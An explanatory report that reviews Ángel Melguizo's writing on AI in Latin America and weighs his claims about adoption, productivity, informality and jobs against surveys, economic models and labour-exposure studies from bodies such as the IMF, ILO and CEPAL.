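# Ángel Melguizo's op-eds on AI adoption, productivity and jobs in Latin America

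## Ángel Melguizo and his writing on AI

Ángel Melguizo is a Spanish economist who writes about digital policy in Latin America and, increasingly since 2023, about artificial intelligence (AI). He is a partner at ARGIA Green, Tech & Economics, a consultancy he co-founded, and has advised UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, on the ethics of AI in the region. Broadly, he argues that AI could speed up growth in Latin America and that the region should invest in it now, while it is still connecting its population to the internet.

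Melguizo has published little of this argument in newspapers. A search under his name turns up one press column on AI and Latin America, which is about energy, water and biodiversity. He gives his views on adoption and skills in an interview and in reports and books he wrote with others, most often Víctor Muñoz, his ARGIA co-founder.

### Career and interests

Melguizo earned his first degree and doctorate in economics at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid. MWC Barcelona's *Angel Melguizo*, a speaker biography for the mobile industry's annual congress, gives the fullest account of his posts. He was a principal economist at the Spanish bank BBVA and a senior adviser in the Economic Office of the President of the Spanish Government, which is the prime minister's economic staff. He was a senior specialist at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in Latin America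 and the Caribbean, and headed the Latin America and Caribbean unit at the Development Centre of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. He was also vice-president for economic, external and regulatory affairs at AT&T VRIO Latin America, the American telecoms company's pay-television business in the region.

According to *Angel Melguizo*, a profile on The Org, a site that compiles company staff lists, he left AT&T in November 2021, began advising UNESCO in May 2022 and joined ARGIA in June 2023. None of the institutions he worked for confirms those dates. The UNESCO role seems to have ended, since MWC Barcelona and *Ángel Melguizo*, his profile at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), both describe it in the past tense. ECFR, a think-tank, now lists him as a former visiting fellow. He remains a senior research adviser at Oxford University's TIDE Centre,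 which studies technology and industrialisation in developing countries.

He has also worked for companies with a stake in digital policy. M360 Series' *Ángel Melguizo*, an undated conference biography, describes him as an "external advisor for leading telecommunication & media companies", without naming any, and as director for the Americas of asw_Replica, a data analytics start-up. The Org also lists him as a past member of a Latin American policy group at the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Operators gain when more people go online and when public money builds networks in unprofitable areas. Their interests therefore align with Melguizo's case for closing the digital divide, the gap between those who have the connection, devices and skills to use digital tools and those who do not.

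The case may still be right. The IDB, which has no telecoms business, estimates that the region needs $50 billion to close the gap, according to AS/COA's *What AI's "Tectonic Change" Means for Latin America*, a summary of a podcast interview with Melguizo. However, the IDB is also one of his former employers. His telecoms background may show more in ECFR's *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU’s digital drift*, a commentary on Europe written in early 2025. In it, he includes telecommunications among the industries where American technology companies are encroaching on European firms, and gives WhatsApp as the example.

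### The column

Latinoamérica21's *From whales to algorithms* (2025) appeared on 27 August 2025 on a website of opinion and analysis about Latin America. UNDP's *From whales to algorithms* (2025), which is nearly the same text, had appeared on the United Nations Development Programme's blog a day earlier. Renewable Matter's *Ángel Melguizo* shows that the magazine also ran the piece, with an Italian version. Latinoamérica21's *Our columnists* lists nothing else under Melguizo's name.

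Latinoamérica21 credits the article to both Melguizo and Muñoz, and its entry for Amir Lebdioui, who directs the TIDE Centre, also includes it.

The three authors start with an unsourced projection that AI could contribute up to 5.4% of regional GDP, or about $0.5 trillion, by 2030. They then discuss AI's use of resources, writing that electricity use by Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rose by 78% between 2020 and 2023, to more than 100 terawatt-hours, and that the companies' operational greenhouse gas emissions rose by 62%. New data centres have caused disputes in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, where water is already short.

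Their remedy is biomimicry, or copying designs from nature. Engineers might cool data centres the way termite mounds stay cool, or route data the way a fungus spreads its threads. Latin America and the Caribbean hold 60% of the world's land biodiversity, so the authors think the region could lead in this kind of design if governments set sustainability standards and funded the research.

The argument is weak where it moves from biodiversity to leadership. The column opens with the humpback whale, whose bumpy fins inspired steadier wind turbines, and links to a news item from Harvard's engineering school. A laboratory in Massachusetts can study a whale's fin as well as one in Belém can, and probably with more money. The authors partly concede this when they say that the region's universities lack specialised laboratories and have lost scientists to emigration. They also say that biomimicry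 in AI is at an early stage, and their working examples are turbines and ships, not computers.

Towards the end, they welcome an initiative on nature-inspired energy that the TIDE Centre was to launch at COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil. Lebdioui's entry at Latinoamérica21 shows his connection to the centre. Melguizo's entry there lists only UNESCO and ARGIA, but his UNDP author page for the blog version, *Angel Melguizo*, lists the Oxford post.

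The column does not discuss jobs, informal work or inequality, and the closest it comes to productivity is the GDP projection.

Melguizo may have written other columns. Searches for his name find none in El País, Mexico's El Economista, the Spanish business daily Cinco Días or the blog of CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, but Expansión, another business title, might have some. *Iberoamérica 4.0*, the June 2024 issue of a magazine from the Organisation of Ibero-American States (OEI), is about AI and productivity, but he wrote none of its nine articles.

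### Reports, books and an interview

Melguizo makes more of his economic argument in his longer works. *Caminos innovadores de inversión, cooperación y alianza digital*, written for CAF (Beliz, Melguizo and Muñoz, 2023), sets out where Europe could invest in the region's digital economy, under the headings of secure and inclusive connectivity, digital talent, more agile government and a technological renewal of industry. AI was a minor topic for him then. Slides he presented the same year, which Fundación Carolina (2023) put online, list it on the same line as cryptocurrencies, privacy and global taxation, among issues that need regulatory solutions.

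AI has become the main subject in Melguizo's AS/COA interview, given after he joined ARGIA. He called it "a digital revolution that Latin America cannot miss". When the interviewer, Luisa Leme, raised the digital divide, he said the region had to deal with the divide and AI at the same time, rather than the divide first. He said roughly a third of Latin Americans lack the connection or the skills to benefit, and he wanted policy to concentrate on them too. This is the clearest statement of his position, but it leaves open how to split a limited budget between AI and the digital divide.

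Four works followed in 2025, beginning with the ECFR commentary. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just released a cheap and capable model, and Melguizo concluded that the European Union should stop trying to catch up in hardware and instead build smaller models for industries in which it is already strong, such as energy and pharmaceuticals. This advice would apply only partly to Latin America, because it relies on large, digitised companies that already produce the data to train such models.

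In April, Torreblanca, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) made recommendations in *Conectando regiones, cerrando brechas, construyendo soberanía* for the digital alliance between the EU and Latin America, which they said a worsening international climate had made urgent. In July, Muñoz, Balmaseda and Melguizo (2025) published *Habilidades para la economía digital*, a book on the economic and social effects of teaching digital skills. They name low productivity and high informality among the region's structural problems. The August column draws on *AI, Biodiversity and Energy in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a background paper for UNDP's regional human development report in which Lebdioui, Melguizo and Muñoz (2025) call for a move away from resource-intensive AI.

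*The Green Code*, a book Melguizo wrote with Muñoz, is also about energy. Its subtitle includes the phrase "how energy efficiencies will decide the digital race". A shorter version of MWC Barcelona's page *Angel Melguizo* mentions the book as a recent publication. Muñoz's site, victormunoz.me, adds *Digitales, verdes y aliados*, on the effects of Global Gateway, the EU's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The site also lists several unsigned pieces on AI, but nothing connects them to Melguizo.

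| Date | Work | Form | Written with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Beliz and colleagues | Report for CAF | Gustavo Beliz, Víctor Muñoz |
| 2023 | Fundación Carolina | Slides | – |
| Mid-2023 or later | AS/COA | Podcast interview | Luisa Leme (interviewer) |
| Early 2025 | ECFR | Commentary on the EU | – |
| April 2025 | Torreblanca and colleagues | Report | José Ignacio Torreblanca, Irene Sánchez, Manuel Acevedo, Víctor Muñoz |
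| July 2025 | Muñoz and colleagues | Book | Víctor Muñoz, Manuel Balmaseda |
| August 2025 | Lebdioui and colleagues | Background paper for UNDP | Amir Lebdioui, Víctor Muñoz |
| 27 August 2025 | Latinoamérica21 | Press column | Amir Lebdioui, Víctor Muñoz |
| Undated | *The Green Code* | Book | Víctor Muñoz |
| Undated | *Digitales, verdes y aliados* | Report on Global Gateway | A. Aguilar, Manuel Balmaseda, Víctor Muñoz |

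Over these years his emphasis moved from cables and skills to AI itself, and then to the power and water that AI needs. It is hard to tell whether he changed his mind, because as a consultant he wrote what clients asked for. CAF wanted a list of investments, and UNDP wanted a paper for a report on human development. The 2023 slides also already linked the digital transition to the environmental one. Skills remained a theme throughout the period, from "digital talent" in the CAF report to the book of July 2025.

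### The region's economy and the terms of the debate

The background to all these works is Latin America's long economic disappointment. Some economists call 2014 to 2024 the region's new lost decade, after the one that followed the debt crisis of the 1980s. Enrique Zapata of CAF, writing for the OEI, puts the region's productivity well below that of other parts of the world. In the same issue, Luis Enrique García, a former president of CAF, blames dependence on raw-material exports, low saving and investment, and repeated bouts of inflation and debt.

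Rodolfo Barrere and Laura Trama, who work on science indicators for the OEI, report that Latin America spends 0.61% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.73% in the OECD countries, and that its firms innovate mainly by buying machinery and equipment. Of the firms that innovate, only a third in Uruguay and Costa Rica carry out research, and fewer than a fifth do in Chile, Peru and Ecuador. Such firms will mostly buy their AI from abroad, so the gains will depend on how they use it.

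Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Income per person depends on it in a simple way:

output per person = output per hour × hours per worker × share of the population in work

Hours and employment cannot rise forever, so lasting growth has to come from output per hour. But productivity can rise whether a firm keeps its workers or cuts jobs. Suppose a firm of ten people produces 100 units a month. With AI, it might produce 120 units with the same ten people, which is 12 each, or the same 100 units with eight people, which is 12.5 each. Productivity is slightly higher in the second case, where two people lose their jobs.

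What happens to the two workers who lost their jobs depends a good deal on informality, meaning work or business outside tax, labour-law and social-security coverage. About half of the region's workers are informal, by the usual estimates. Many have no unemployment insurance and take whatever work they can find. If the two turn to street selling and produce the equivalent of 3 units each, the original ten people now produce 106 units. Productivity has risen by 25% inside the firm but by only 6% across the group. A study of formal companies alone would report the 25% gain.

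AI adoption is the use of AI by people or firms, and surveys differ on how much use counts. A survey may put a person who tried a chatbot once in the same category as a bank that runs its credit checks on AI. Adoption is also separate from whether a business is legally registered, so a street seller with a smartphone may use AI when a registered company does not.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically perform or help with, whether or not anyone uses it. Researchers estimate this share by breaking the job into tasks and assessing each one. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks and AI could handle or speed up six of them, such as entering invoices or matching payments, the job is 60% exposed, even if the office still keeps its accounts on paper.

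Exposure to AI can lead to automation, where AI does a task in place of the worker, or to augmentation, where it helps the worker do the task better or faster. Both can happen in one job. A bookkeeper's software may enter invoices by itself and also help the bookkeeper draft advice to clients. Augmentation is gentler on the worker, but it doesn't guarantee that the number of jobs will stay the same. If each bookkeeper can serve twice as many clients, the office needs the same staff only if it finds twice as many clients, which an exposure score doesn't measure.

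## Adoption and productivity: surveys, projections and observed results

Melguizo's own claims about AI and productivity are mostly qualitative. He told AS/COA that AI brings a "tectonic change" and that Latin America should invest in it at once. In the UNDP paper, Lebdioui, Melguizo and colleagues wrote that AI could boost economic growth. In the book, Muñoz, Melguizo and colleagues wrote that developing countries without the skills to use AI risk falling further behind in productivity. The book's economic model estimates the growth that would come from closing skills gaps and investing in technology generally, not AI specifically.

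The figure he cites most prominently, 5.4% of regional GDP by 2030 in the Latinoamérica21 column, comes from someone else. In *Inteligencia artificial* (2024), Melguizo's partner Muñoz, writing alone, takes the same 5.4% from UNDP. The figure is probably older than that, since PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, published the same two numbers for Latin America, 5.4% and $0.5 trillion, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. Spread over 2017 to 2030, 5.4% is about 0.4% a year.

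### From a faster task to national productivity

Suppose an insurance clerk spends a fifth of the week writing letters, and AI halves that time, saving 10% of the week. If the saved hours go into equally useful work, output per hour rises by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9). But if one overworked manager has to approve every claim, the firm settles no more claims than before, even though the letters go out sooner.

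The national gain depends on the share of GDP produced by firms that get past this stage. If that share is a fifth, an 11% productivity gain in those firms raises national output by about 2.2% for the same hours of work.

One such bottleneck is data analysis. Zhang and Melguizo (2022), whom Muñoz cites, reported that 70% of decision-makers collect data faster than they can analyse it. AI could help their organisations by speeding up analysis, but someone still has to act on the results.

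Small and informal firms often have more trouble adopting AI or benefiting from it. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Stagnant Productivity in Latin America*, a 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bakker, Chen and colleagues, describes informal firms as short of finance and less likely to adopt new technology. It cites an estimate that they are only 15% as productive as formal firms. Registered small businesses struggle too. Dinero, a Salvadoran business site, reports on a recent regional survey in which large companies account for most use of AI and six in ten small and medium-sized firms see no measurable benefit.

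The 15% estimate implies that informality hardly reduces the national productivity gain from AI, because informal firms produce so little in the first place. Suppose half of 100 workers are informal, and each formal worker produces 100 units and each informal worker 15. Together they produce 5,750. If AI makes the formal workers 10% more productive and does nothing for the others, the total rises by 8.7%, to 6,250, but half the workers get none of the gain.

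Moving workers out of informality could matter almost as much. If five of the 50 informal workers took formal jobs and became as productive as their new colleagues, output would rise by 7.4% without any AI. That assumption is generous, since a study that Bakker and colleagues cite found that workers in Peru who made the move earned only 54% more. If output rose in line with those wages, the gain would be 0.7%.

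Bakker and colleagues nevertheless put most of their hope in this route, expecting AI to make formal firms more productive so that they grow and hire informal workers. They also describe a more direct way for informal traders to benefit. Digital wallets have helped raise financial inclusion in Peru from 53% to 65% of adults, and banks can use the payment records to decide whom to lend to. AI could make those decisions cheaper, though the gains so far have come from the wallets.

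### What the adoption surveys measure

In its introduction to Melguizo's interview, AS/COA reports that 45% of Latin American businesses were using AI in 2022 and that ChatGPT had some 300 million users in the region. Neither figure is in the words it quotes from him, so they shouldn't count as his claims. AS/COA does not say who measured either.

The ChatGPT figure is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI announced about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023 and did not announce 300 million until December 2024. Counting everyone who had ever opened an account would give a higher number, but Latin America alone would hardly have three times the worldwide weekly total.

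More recent data suggest the same. According to slides that the UN's telecommunications agency put online in May (ITU, 2026), Latin America and the Caribbean have 11% of the world's AI users. If 300 million people were 11% of the total, the world would have had 2.7 billion users when the interview came out. Somebody may have mistaken visits for users, since one person can visit a site dozens of times a month.

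The 45% is harder to check because estimates of business use differ widely. The ITU slides put adoption by the region's enterprises at 9.1%, compared with 20.2% in the OECD. Two months later, IDB's *Will AI Boost Productivity—or Widen Inequality?* (2026) put the share of firms using AI tools at around 80%. In 2024, Bakker and colleagues had also cited about 80%, from a survey by the market researcher Insider Intelligence.

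The economy could not have changed enough in two months to explain a gap between 9% and 80%, so the surveys must have asked different firms or counted different things as use. A survey of large companies that counts any trial will give a higher number than one that includes small firms and asks about regular use. The 45% could be accurate for some group of companies, but it can't be the starting point of a trend.

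In October 2025, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 129 business leaders in the region. The Forum's *Latin America in the Intelligent Age* (2026) reports that 23% of organisations, about 30, were generating some economic value from AI, and 6%, about eight, were generating significant value. The IDB gives the same percentages, but they probably come from the same survey and so aren't independent confirmation.

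AI readiness indices cannot replace adoption rates. Muñoz compares Latin America's "adoption index" of 12.78 with Europe's 27.61, but these scores come from the Tortoise index, which combines investment, innovation and implementation. The Latin American AI Index, by the UN's regional economic commission (CEPAL) and Chile's national AI centre, also ranks countries on a mix of conditions. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay lead its 2026 edition, and gaps persist in infrastructure, computing power and investment, according to TeleSemana's *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026).

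Individuals seem to be ahead of companies. The region has about 8% of the world's population but, in the ITU slides, 11% of AI users and 14% of AI traffic. It receives only 2.6% of global AI investment. These figures are fairly good support for Melguizo's view that Latin America need not finish connecting everyone before it turns to AI, since many people there already use it. They don't measure whether using AI makes those people more productive.

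### Economic models and projections

The IMF paper by Bakker and colleagues is now two years old and is useful mainly for its reasoning. They adapted a model of how earlier technologies spread, which separates the delay before a country starts using a technology from how intensively it uses the technology afterwards. Over the past two centuries, poorer countries have caught up on the first and fallen further behind on the second. For each region, the model describes intensity as

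ln(intensity) = θ + μ × (year of invention − 1820)

where θ is a constant and μ is the change in intensity from older inventions to newer ones. The authors assume that delays will go on shrinking, and give two scenarios for intensity:

- In the pessimistic one, Latin America follows its historical trend, made worse by lower exposure. The authors class 39% of the region's labour force as highly exposed to AI, compared with 59% in the United States, and they divide μ by the ratio of the two, 0.66. This makes the trend about one and a half times as steep. By 2050 the region is growing at about 65% of the US rate.
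- In the aspirational one, the region halves both the intensity gap and the exposure gap by 2050. Its growth overtakes North America's before then.

Both outcomes largely follow from the paper's assumptions, and the paper says its second scenario is deliberately drastic to show how much intensive use matters. The model also doesn't fit the past especially well. For 1950 to 2000, it has Latin America growing half a percentage point a year more slowly than the United States and Canada, when the actual gap was 0.1 points. The paper does support Melguizo on timing, since it expects AI to spread faster than the internet did because AI needs less capital and infrastructure.

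*Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, a study for CEPAL by Jung and Katz (2025), uses data on AI spending from 2019 to 2023 in 26 countries, six of them Latin American. It fits a model in which output depends on capital, workers with higher education and workers without it, and AI spending can make capital or educated workers more productive. The study found an effect on educated workers and none on capital. Overall, 1% more AI spending was associated with 0.036% more GDP.

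By this estimate, the 42.5% rise in Mexico's AI spending over the four years added 42.5 × 0.036%, or 1.5%, to GDP. Jung and Katz put that at $20 billion in total, or $5 billion a year. But Mexico's AI spending had risen by only $196 million, so each extra dollar would have produced about $100 of GDP, which is implausibly high. Countries that spend more on AI are probably also investing in other technology and training, and the estimate may include some of the effects of those investments. Jung and Katz correct for the possibility that growth drives AI spending, but their sample is small, with five years of data from 26 countries.

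Jung and Katz's choice of dates also inflates the totals. Spending fell between 2019 and 2023 in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Peru, so they start counting in 2020 or 2021 for those countries. Across the whole region, spending grew by 7.3% over the full period. At their own rate, that comes to about 0.26% of GDP over four years, or less than 0.1% a year.

ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that period. A newer study by the same two economists, *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI* (Katz and Jung Lusiardo, 2026), modelled 67 countries from 2022 to 2025 and found that generative AI had raised the productivity of most workers, whatever their education. If that holds for Latin America, the region's shortage of graduates is less of an obstacle than the CEPAL study implied.

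The World Economic Forum makes the most optimistic projection. Its January 2026 report with McKinsey estimates that AI could create $1.1 trillion to $1.7 trillion a year in the region, two to three times the amount in Melguizo's column. About 60% of this would come from analytical AI, the older kind that makes forecasts and finds patterns in data. The report also estimates that AI could raise productivity by 1.9% to 2.3% a year by 2030, but explains this range only as "based on our estimates".

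The 1.9% to 2.3% range is probably meant as extra annual growth rather than total growth. The World Economic Forum calls it a "productivity boost", and McKinsey's *From potential to productivity* describes AI as raising productivity by that much each year. Both phrases describe the effect of AI alone. But neither organisation writes "percentage points" or names a baseline, and both quote the range alongside the region's past growth of 0.4% a year, so it is easy to read as the new total.

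The difference adds up over time. The table extends each reading to ten years, which is longer than the report's own horizon of 2030.

| Reading | Growth per year | Change in productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2000–2024 continues | 0.4% | +4% |
| Trend of 2015–2024 continues | −0.3% | −3% |
| AI range is total growth | 1.9% to 2.3% | +21% to +26% |
| AI range is added to 0.4% | 2.3% to 2.7% | +26% to +31% |
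| AI range is added to −0.3% | 1.6% to 2.0% | +17% to +22% |

On any of these readings, AI would raise Latin American productivity more in a decade than all other factors did in the past 25 years. Melguizo's 5.4% is modest by comparison. The projections can support his claim that the potential gains are large enough to be worth pursuing, but they can't show that the region is on course to achieve them.

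### Observed results

The World Economic Forum finds that AI use in Latin America is growing, particularly in customer service and software engineering, but that its economic value remains limited. An insurance firm, for example, might write letters faster without settling more claims.

Katz and Jung Lusiardo's results also come from past data and support Melguizo's general claim that AI can raise productivity. But they are estimates for whole countries, so they can't show which firms gained or what those firms did differently.

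The figures for Latin American firms, 23% reporting some value from AI and 6% reporting a lot, are weaker evidence because managers are judging their own projects. The low numbers don't refute Melguizo either. The IDB compares AI with electricity, which did little for factories in the early twentieth century until their owners redesigned production around it. It adds that many of the region's firms are still stuck at the pilot stage.

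However, people can use the comparison with electricity to excuse poor results for a long time. A stricter test would compare sales and working hours over time at Latin American firms that adopted AI early with those at similar firms that adopted it later or not at all. It would need to include firms with only a few employees, where saving an hour may not bring in more customers.

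## Jobs, informality and inequality: studies of who is affected

Melguizo expects AI to change many more jobs than it eliminates. He makes this case most fully in the 2025 book on digital skills, where Muñoz and colleagues conclude that AI will create work in emerging sectors and that mass displacement is the lesser concern. The forecasts they cite disagree widely. The World Economic Forum projects 78 million new jobs worldwide by 2030, while the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. Muñoz and colleagues don't explain why the more optimistic forecasts deserve more weight. They also write, in a passage on Latin America, that 12 million people will need to change occupation by 2030, but this appears to be McKinsey's estimate for the United States.

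Melguizo and his co-authors argue that workers must keep updating their digital skills to avoid slipping into informal work, but he does not predict that AI will reduce informality. AS/COA reports his view that AI could help lead to more inclusive policies, but does not explain how. Bakker and colleagues at the IMF describe a more hopeful route, in which AI helps formal firms grow and hire informal workers.

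Retraining would also miss many people who already work informally. The book sorts workers into four groups by education and assumes that those with at least upper-secondary schooling can become more productive through retraining. Workers with only basic education would need ordinary schooling first, and informal workers are more likely to be in that group.

The authors are more pessimistic about inequality. They write that AI could widen it, particularly for women, ethnic minorities, rural people and the poor, partly because of gaps in connectivity and digital skills. Melguizo had earlier told AS/COA that roughly a third of Latin Americans lack the connection or the skills to benefit from AI.

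The estimate that a third of Latin Americans lack the connection or skills to use AI looks low compared with the book's own data. Only about 30% of people in Colombia and Mexico have basic digital skills, compared with 80% in Germany. These are two of the region's largest countries, and their figures could hardly be so low if two-thirds of Latin Americans had both a connection and the skills. Typing a question into a chatbot may take less skill than the tasks in these surveys. If so, a third could be about right for the share of people who can't use AI at all, but it is probably too low for the share who couldn't use it well at work.

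### How researchers measure exposure

The book lists legal services among the fields at high risk of automation and, a few lines later, law among the professions that are hard to automate. Both can be right, because lawyers draft standard contracts, which is easier to automate than persuading judges. Exposure studies deal with this by scoring tasks instead of whole jobs.

*The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* (Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used index from researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The ILO researchers took an international list of 436 occupations with 3,123 tasks and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, rate from 0 to 1 whether it or a similar model could technically do each task. An occupation's score is the average rating of its tasks.

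Suppose an accounts clerk has four tasks, rated 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and a teacher has four rated 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The clerk's average is 0.75 and the teacher's is 0.5, but the spread of the ratings matters too. The clerk's tasks all score high, so the researchers would class the job as open to automation. The teacher's ratings vary widely, so they would class that job as open to augmentation, since AI could help write lesson plans but couldn't run the classroom.

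Researchers then use household surveys to convert occupation scores into numbers of people. The surveys record each worker's occupation, age, sex, education and income, and usually make it possible to tell whether the job is formal. If 50 of the 1,000 workers in a survey are accounts clerks, the researchers count those 5% of jobs as open to automation and can check how many of the clerks are women or have a degree. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, whatever tools they use.

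### How many jobs

The best-known estimates for the region come from a 2024 study by the ILO and the World Bank. The ILO's press summary, *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, gives the main results as ranges. The upper estimate for all exposed jobs is 38%, or 87.8 million, which implies a total of about 231 million jobs (87.8 million ÷ 0.38). The table applies the other percentages to that total.

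| Effect of generative AI | Share of jobs | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Any exposure | 26% to 38% | 60 to 88 million |
| Full automation | 2% to 5% | 5 to 12 million |
| Augmentation | 8% to 14% | 18 to 32 million |

Augmentation is about three or four times as common as automation, which supports Melguizo's argument. But even at the upper estimates, the two cover only half of the exposed jobs. The other half, about 44 million jobs, have a mix of tasks that makes the outcome uncertain. If AI replaced workers in even a third of those, automation would more than double.

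Other estimates of augmentation are similar. UNDP's *Riding the Digital Wave* (2025), which uses IMF data, finds that AI could complement about one in eight jobs in the region, compared with one in four in advanced economies.

Muñoz and colleagues cite larger numbers from a study by Benítez-Rueda and Parrado, which estimated that 84 million jobs in the region would be highly exposed within a year and 114 million by the end of the decade. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado calculated 16 million and 22 million for Mexico, then multiplied by about five to get the regional totals. The totals therefore depend on other countries having roughly Mexico's mix of occupations. They count exposed jobs, but a reader could easily mistake them for job losses.

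The ILO estimates that 17 million workers whose jobs AI could augment, 10 million men and 7 million women, don't have the technology to use it. That is about half of the 32 million in the table. This is good evidence for Melguizo's argument that the region has to close the digital divide and invest in AI at the same time.

Better access would do less for the poorest workers. In Brazil, 8.5% of workers living in poverty have jobs that generative AI could improve, and only 40% of those use digital technology at work. Out of 1,000 poor workers, then, 34 could benefit now, and closing the access gap completely would help another 51. By these scores, the other 915 have jobs that AI could do little to improve, even with better access.

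The scores are also becoming outdated. GPT-4 could draft a letter or summarise a file, but current systems can carry out long sequences of such tasks with little supervision. Some of the jobs that researchers classed as open to augmentation in 2024 may now be open to automation. Ciaschi and colleagues treat the ILO index as an upper limit on displacement, because employers don't automate everything they technically could. That limit was based on the technology of 2023, and newer models have probably raised it.

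Even an up-to-date score wouldn't show whether an employer will buy the software. A firm that pays a clerk $400 a month has less reason to automate the work than one that pays $4,000. The score also omits jobs that AI might create.

### Who is exposed

Ciaschi and colleagues at CEDLAS, a research centre at Argentina's Universidad Nacional de La Plata, combined four exposure indices with household surveys from 14 countries. They found higher risk among women and among younger, more educated and formal workers. The ILO reports the same pattern for automation, but this is limited confirmation because the two studies share an author, Santiago Garganta, and one of the four indices is the ILO's.

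How exposed the best-paid workers appear depends on the index. Two of the indices measure how closely a job's content matches what AI can do, and professionals score high on these. Of the other two, one lowers the score where AI is likely to work alongside a person, for instance in jobs with heavy responsibility, and the other uses a language model to assess legal, ethical and social obstacles as well as technical ones. On these two, exposure levels off or falls towards the top of the income scale. A judge, for example, might appear highly exposed on the first two indices but fairly safe on the others.

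The gap between rich and poor may narrow at first if AI displaces mainly well-paid professionals, but it is more likely to widen if AI displaces office clerks while judges and managers keep their jobs.

Ciaschi and colleagues also simulated how displacement would affect household incomes, and found only moderate rises in inequality and poverty if governments took no action. They call the exercise "highly conjectural". It counts the earnings that workers lose to AI but not those they gain. The ILO expects the gains to go mostly to educated, better-paid workers in formal urban jobs, so counting these gains could make the rise in inequality larger. It could also make the rise in poverty smaller, if richer workers spent more in local shops and markets.

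Melguizo and his co-authors are therefore probably right about the direction of inequality, but their list of vulnerable groups mixes two problems. Women face a higher risk of losing work to AI, partly because so many have clerical jobs. AI may raise other people's incomes and leave those of rural and poor workers unchanged, but these workers mostly don't face a higher risk of losing work to it.

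In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Transformations in Latin America*, a study for the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) in Bonn, Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega (2025) found that exposure to AI rises with education, and more steeply in Latin America than in the OECD. On one of their two indices, a score one point higher was associated with 1.29% more employment growth. The effect on wages was too small to distinguish from zero. Employment grew at the top and bottom of the wage scale and shrank in the middle.

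Average pay in the top fifth fell, but this doesn't necessarily mean anyone took a pay cut. Suppose four people in the top group earn 100 each, and another person joins them after a raise from 60 to 80. The group's average drops from 100 to 96, even though nobody's pay fell.

Exposed jobs grew, which fits Melguizo's optimism but is weak evidence that AI caused the growth. Both indices predate ChatGPT, and many of the jobs that score high on them, such as software jobs, had other reasons to grow. The shrinking middle fits his optimism less well, because workers who leave it can move down as well as up.

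### Does informality protect workers?

The exposure studies generally give informal workers lower scores than formal ones. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes Rojas, Toledo and Rodríguez Repeti (2026) interpret this to mean that low exposure protects informal workers from displacement but also shuts them out of the productivity gains.

Jobs with low scores may still be at risk, however. Almudena Fernández, UNDP's chief economist for the region, estimated that around 3% of jobs are at risk of automation, according to Caribbean Focus. She added that AI's effect on most jobs in the region is unknown, because the jobs are so informal and the businesses so small. Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega cite research on Chile in which an older kind of automation, which took over routine work, affected informal workers three times as much as formal ones. Generative AI, by contrast, is better suited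 to writing and analysis.

Informal workers could also suffer from displacement that happens elsewhere. Montes Rojas and colleagues built a model of an economy in which formal firms import AI and workers can move freely between formal and informal jobs. They then cut the price of AI by 1% and compared two cases:

- If AI substitutes for formal workers, firms need fewer of them, and the informal sector takes in more of the people who lose out.
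- If AI complements formal workers, firms hire more of them, and output, wages and investment rise.

The first case is the slide into informality that Melguizo warns about in his book, and the second resembles what Bakker and colleagues hope for. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with AI when AI gets cheaper, determines which case applies. Montes Rojas and colleagues took their values for it from earlier research on automation, so their model shows what would happen in each case but not which one Latin America is in.

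In the first case, people who were never exposed to AI can still lose income, because the model assumes that each extra informal worker adds less output than the one before. Suppose AI can't do any part of a market seller's job, and ten sellers have total sales of 100 a day. If two laid-off clerks set up stalls and total sales rise only to 108, each seller's daily sales fall from 10 to 9.

The model leaves out some things that matter for inequality. It has one representative household, so it can't show who wins and who loses. It assumes that formal and informal work pay the same wage, although the pay gap is a large part of the problem. It also allows only formal firms to use AI, which excludes a street seller who uses a chatbot to write advertisements or compare suppliers.

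### Evidence from employers and workers

Brazil has some of the first data on what has happened to employment. In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, Duque found that falls in employment and income were concentrated among people aged 18 to 29, and linked these falls to AI replacing entry-level tasks. According to The Brazilian Report's *How AI is impacting Brazil’s young workers*, the study uses household surveys, and the most exposed fields include finance, software and information services.

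Duque also estimates that generative AI affects 30 million Brazilian workers. That is probably a count of workers exposed to AI, rather than of those who have lost work or pay. The result for young workers is more useful. It agrees with the finding of Ciaschi and colleagues that younger workers are at higher risk, and it is hard to reconcile with the purely reassuring view that jobs will only change. AI may not be the only cause, though. High interest rates, for example, can also discourage banks and software companies from hiring beginners.

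Evidence from job advertisements differs. PwC's *Barômetro de Empregos de IA 2026* (2026) divides Brazilian occupations into four groups by exposure to AI. In both the most and the least exposed groups, employers posted about 2.7 times as many advertisements in 2025 as in 2021. Advertisements fell in most groups in 2025, but not in the most exposed one. If AI were already destroying exposed jobs on a large scale, that group should have done worse.

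The two results can both be true. Employers may be advertising for experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners, and a total for all ages would hide the change. Advertisements also include vacancies that only replace people who have left, and they miss most informal work, which people tend to find through family or friends.

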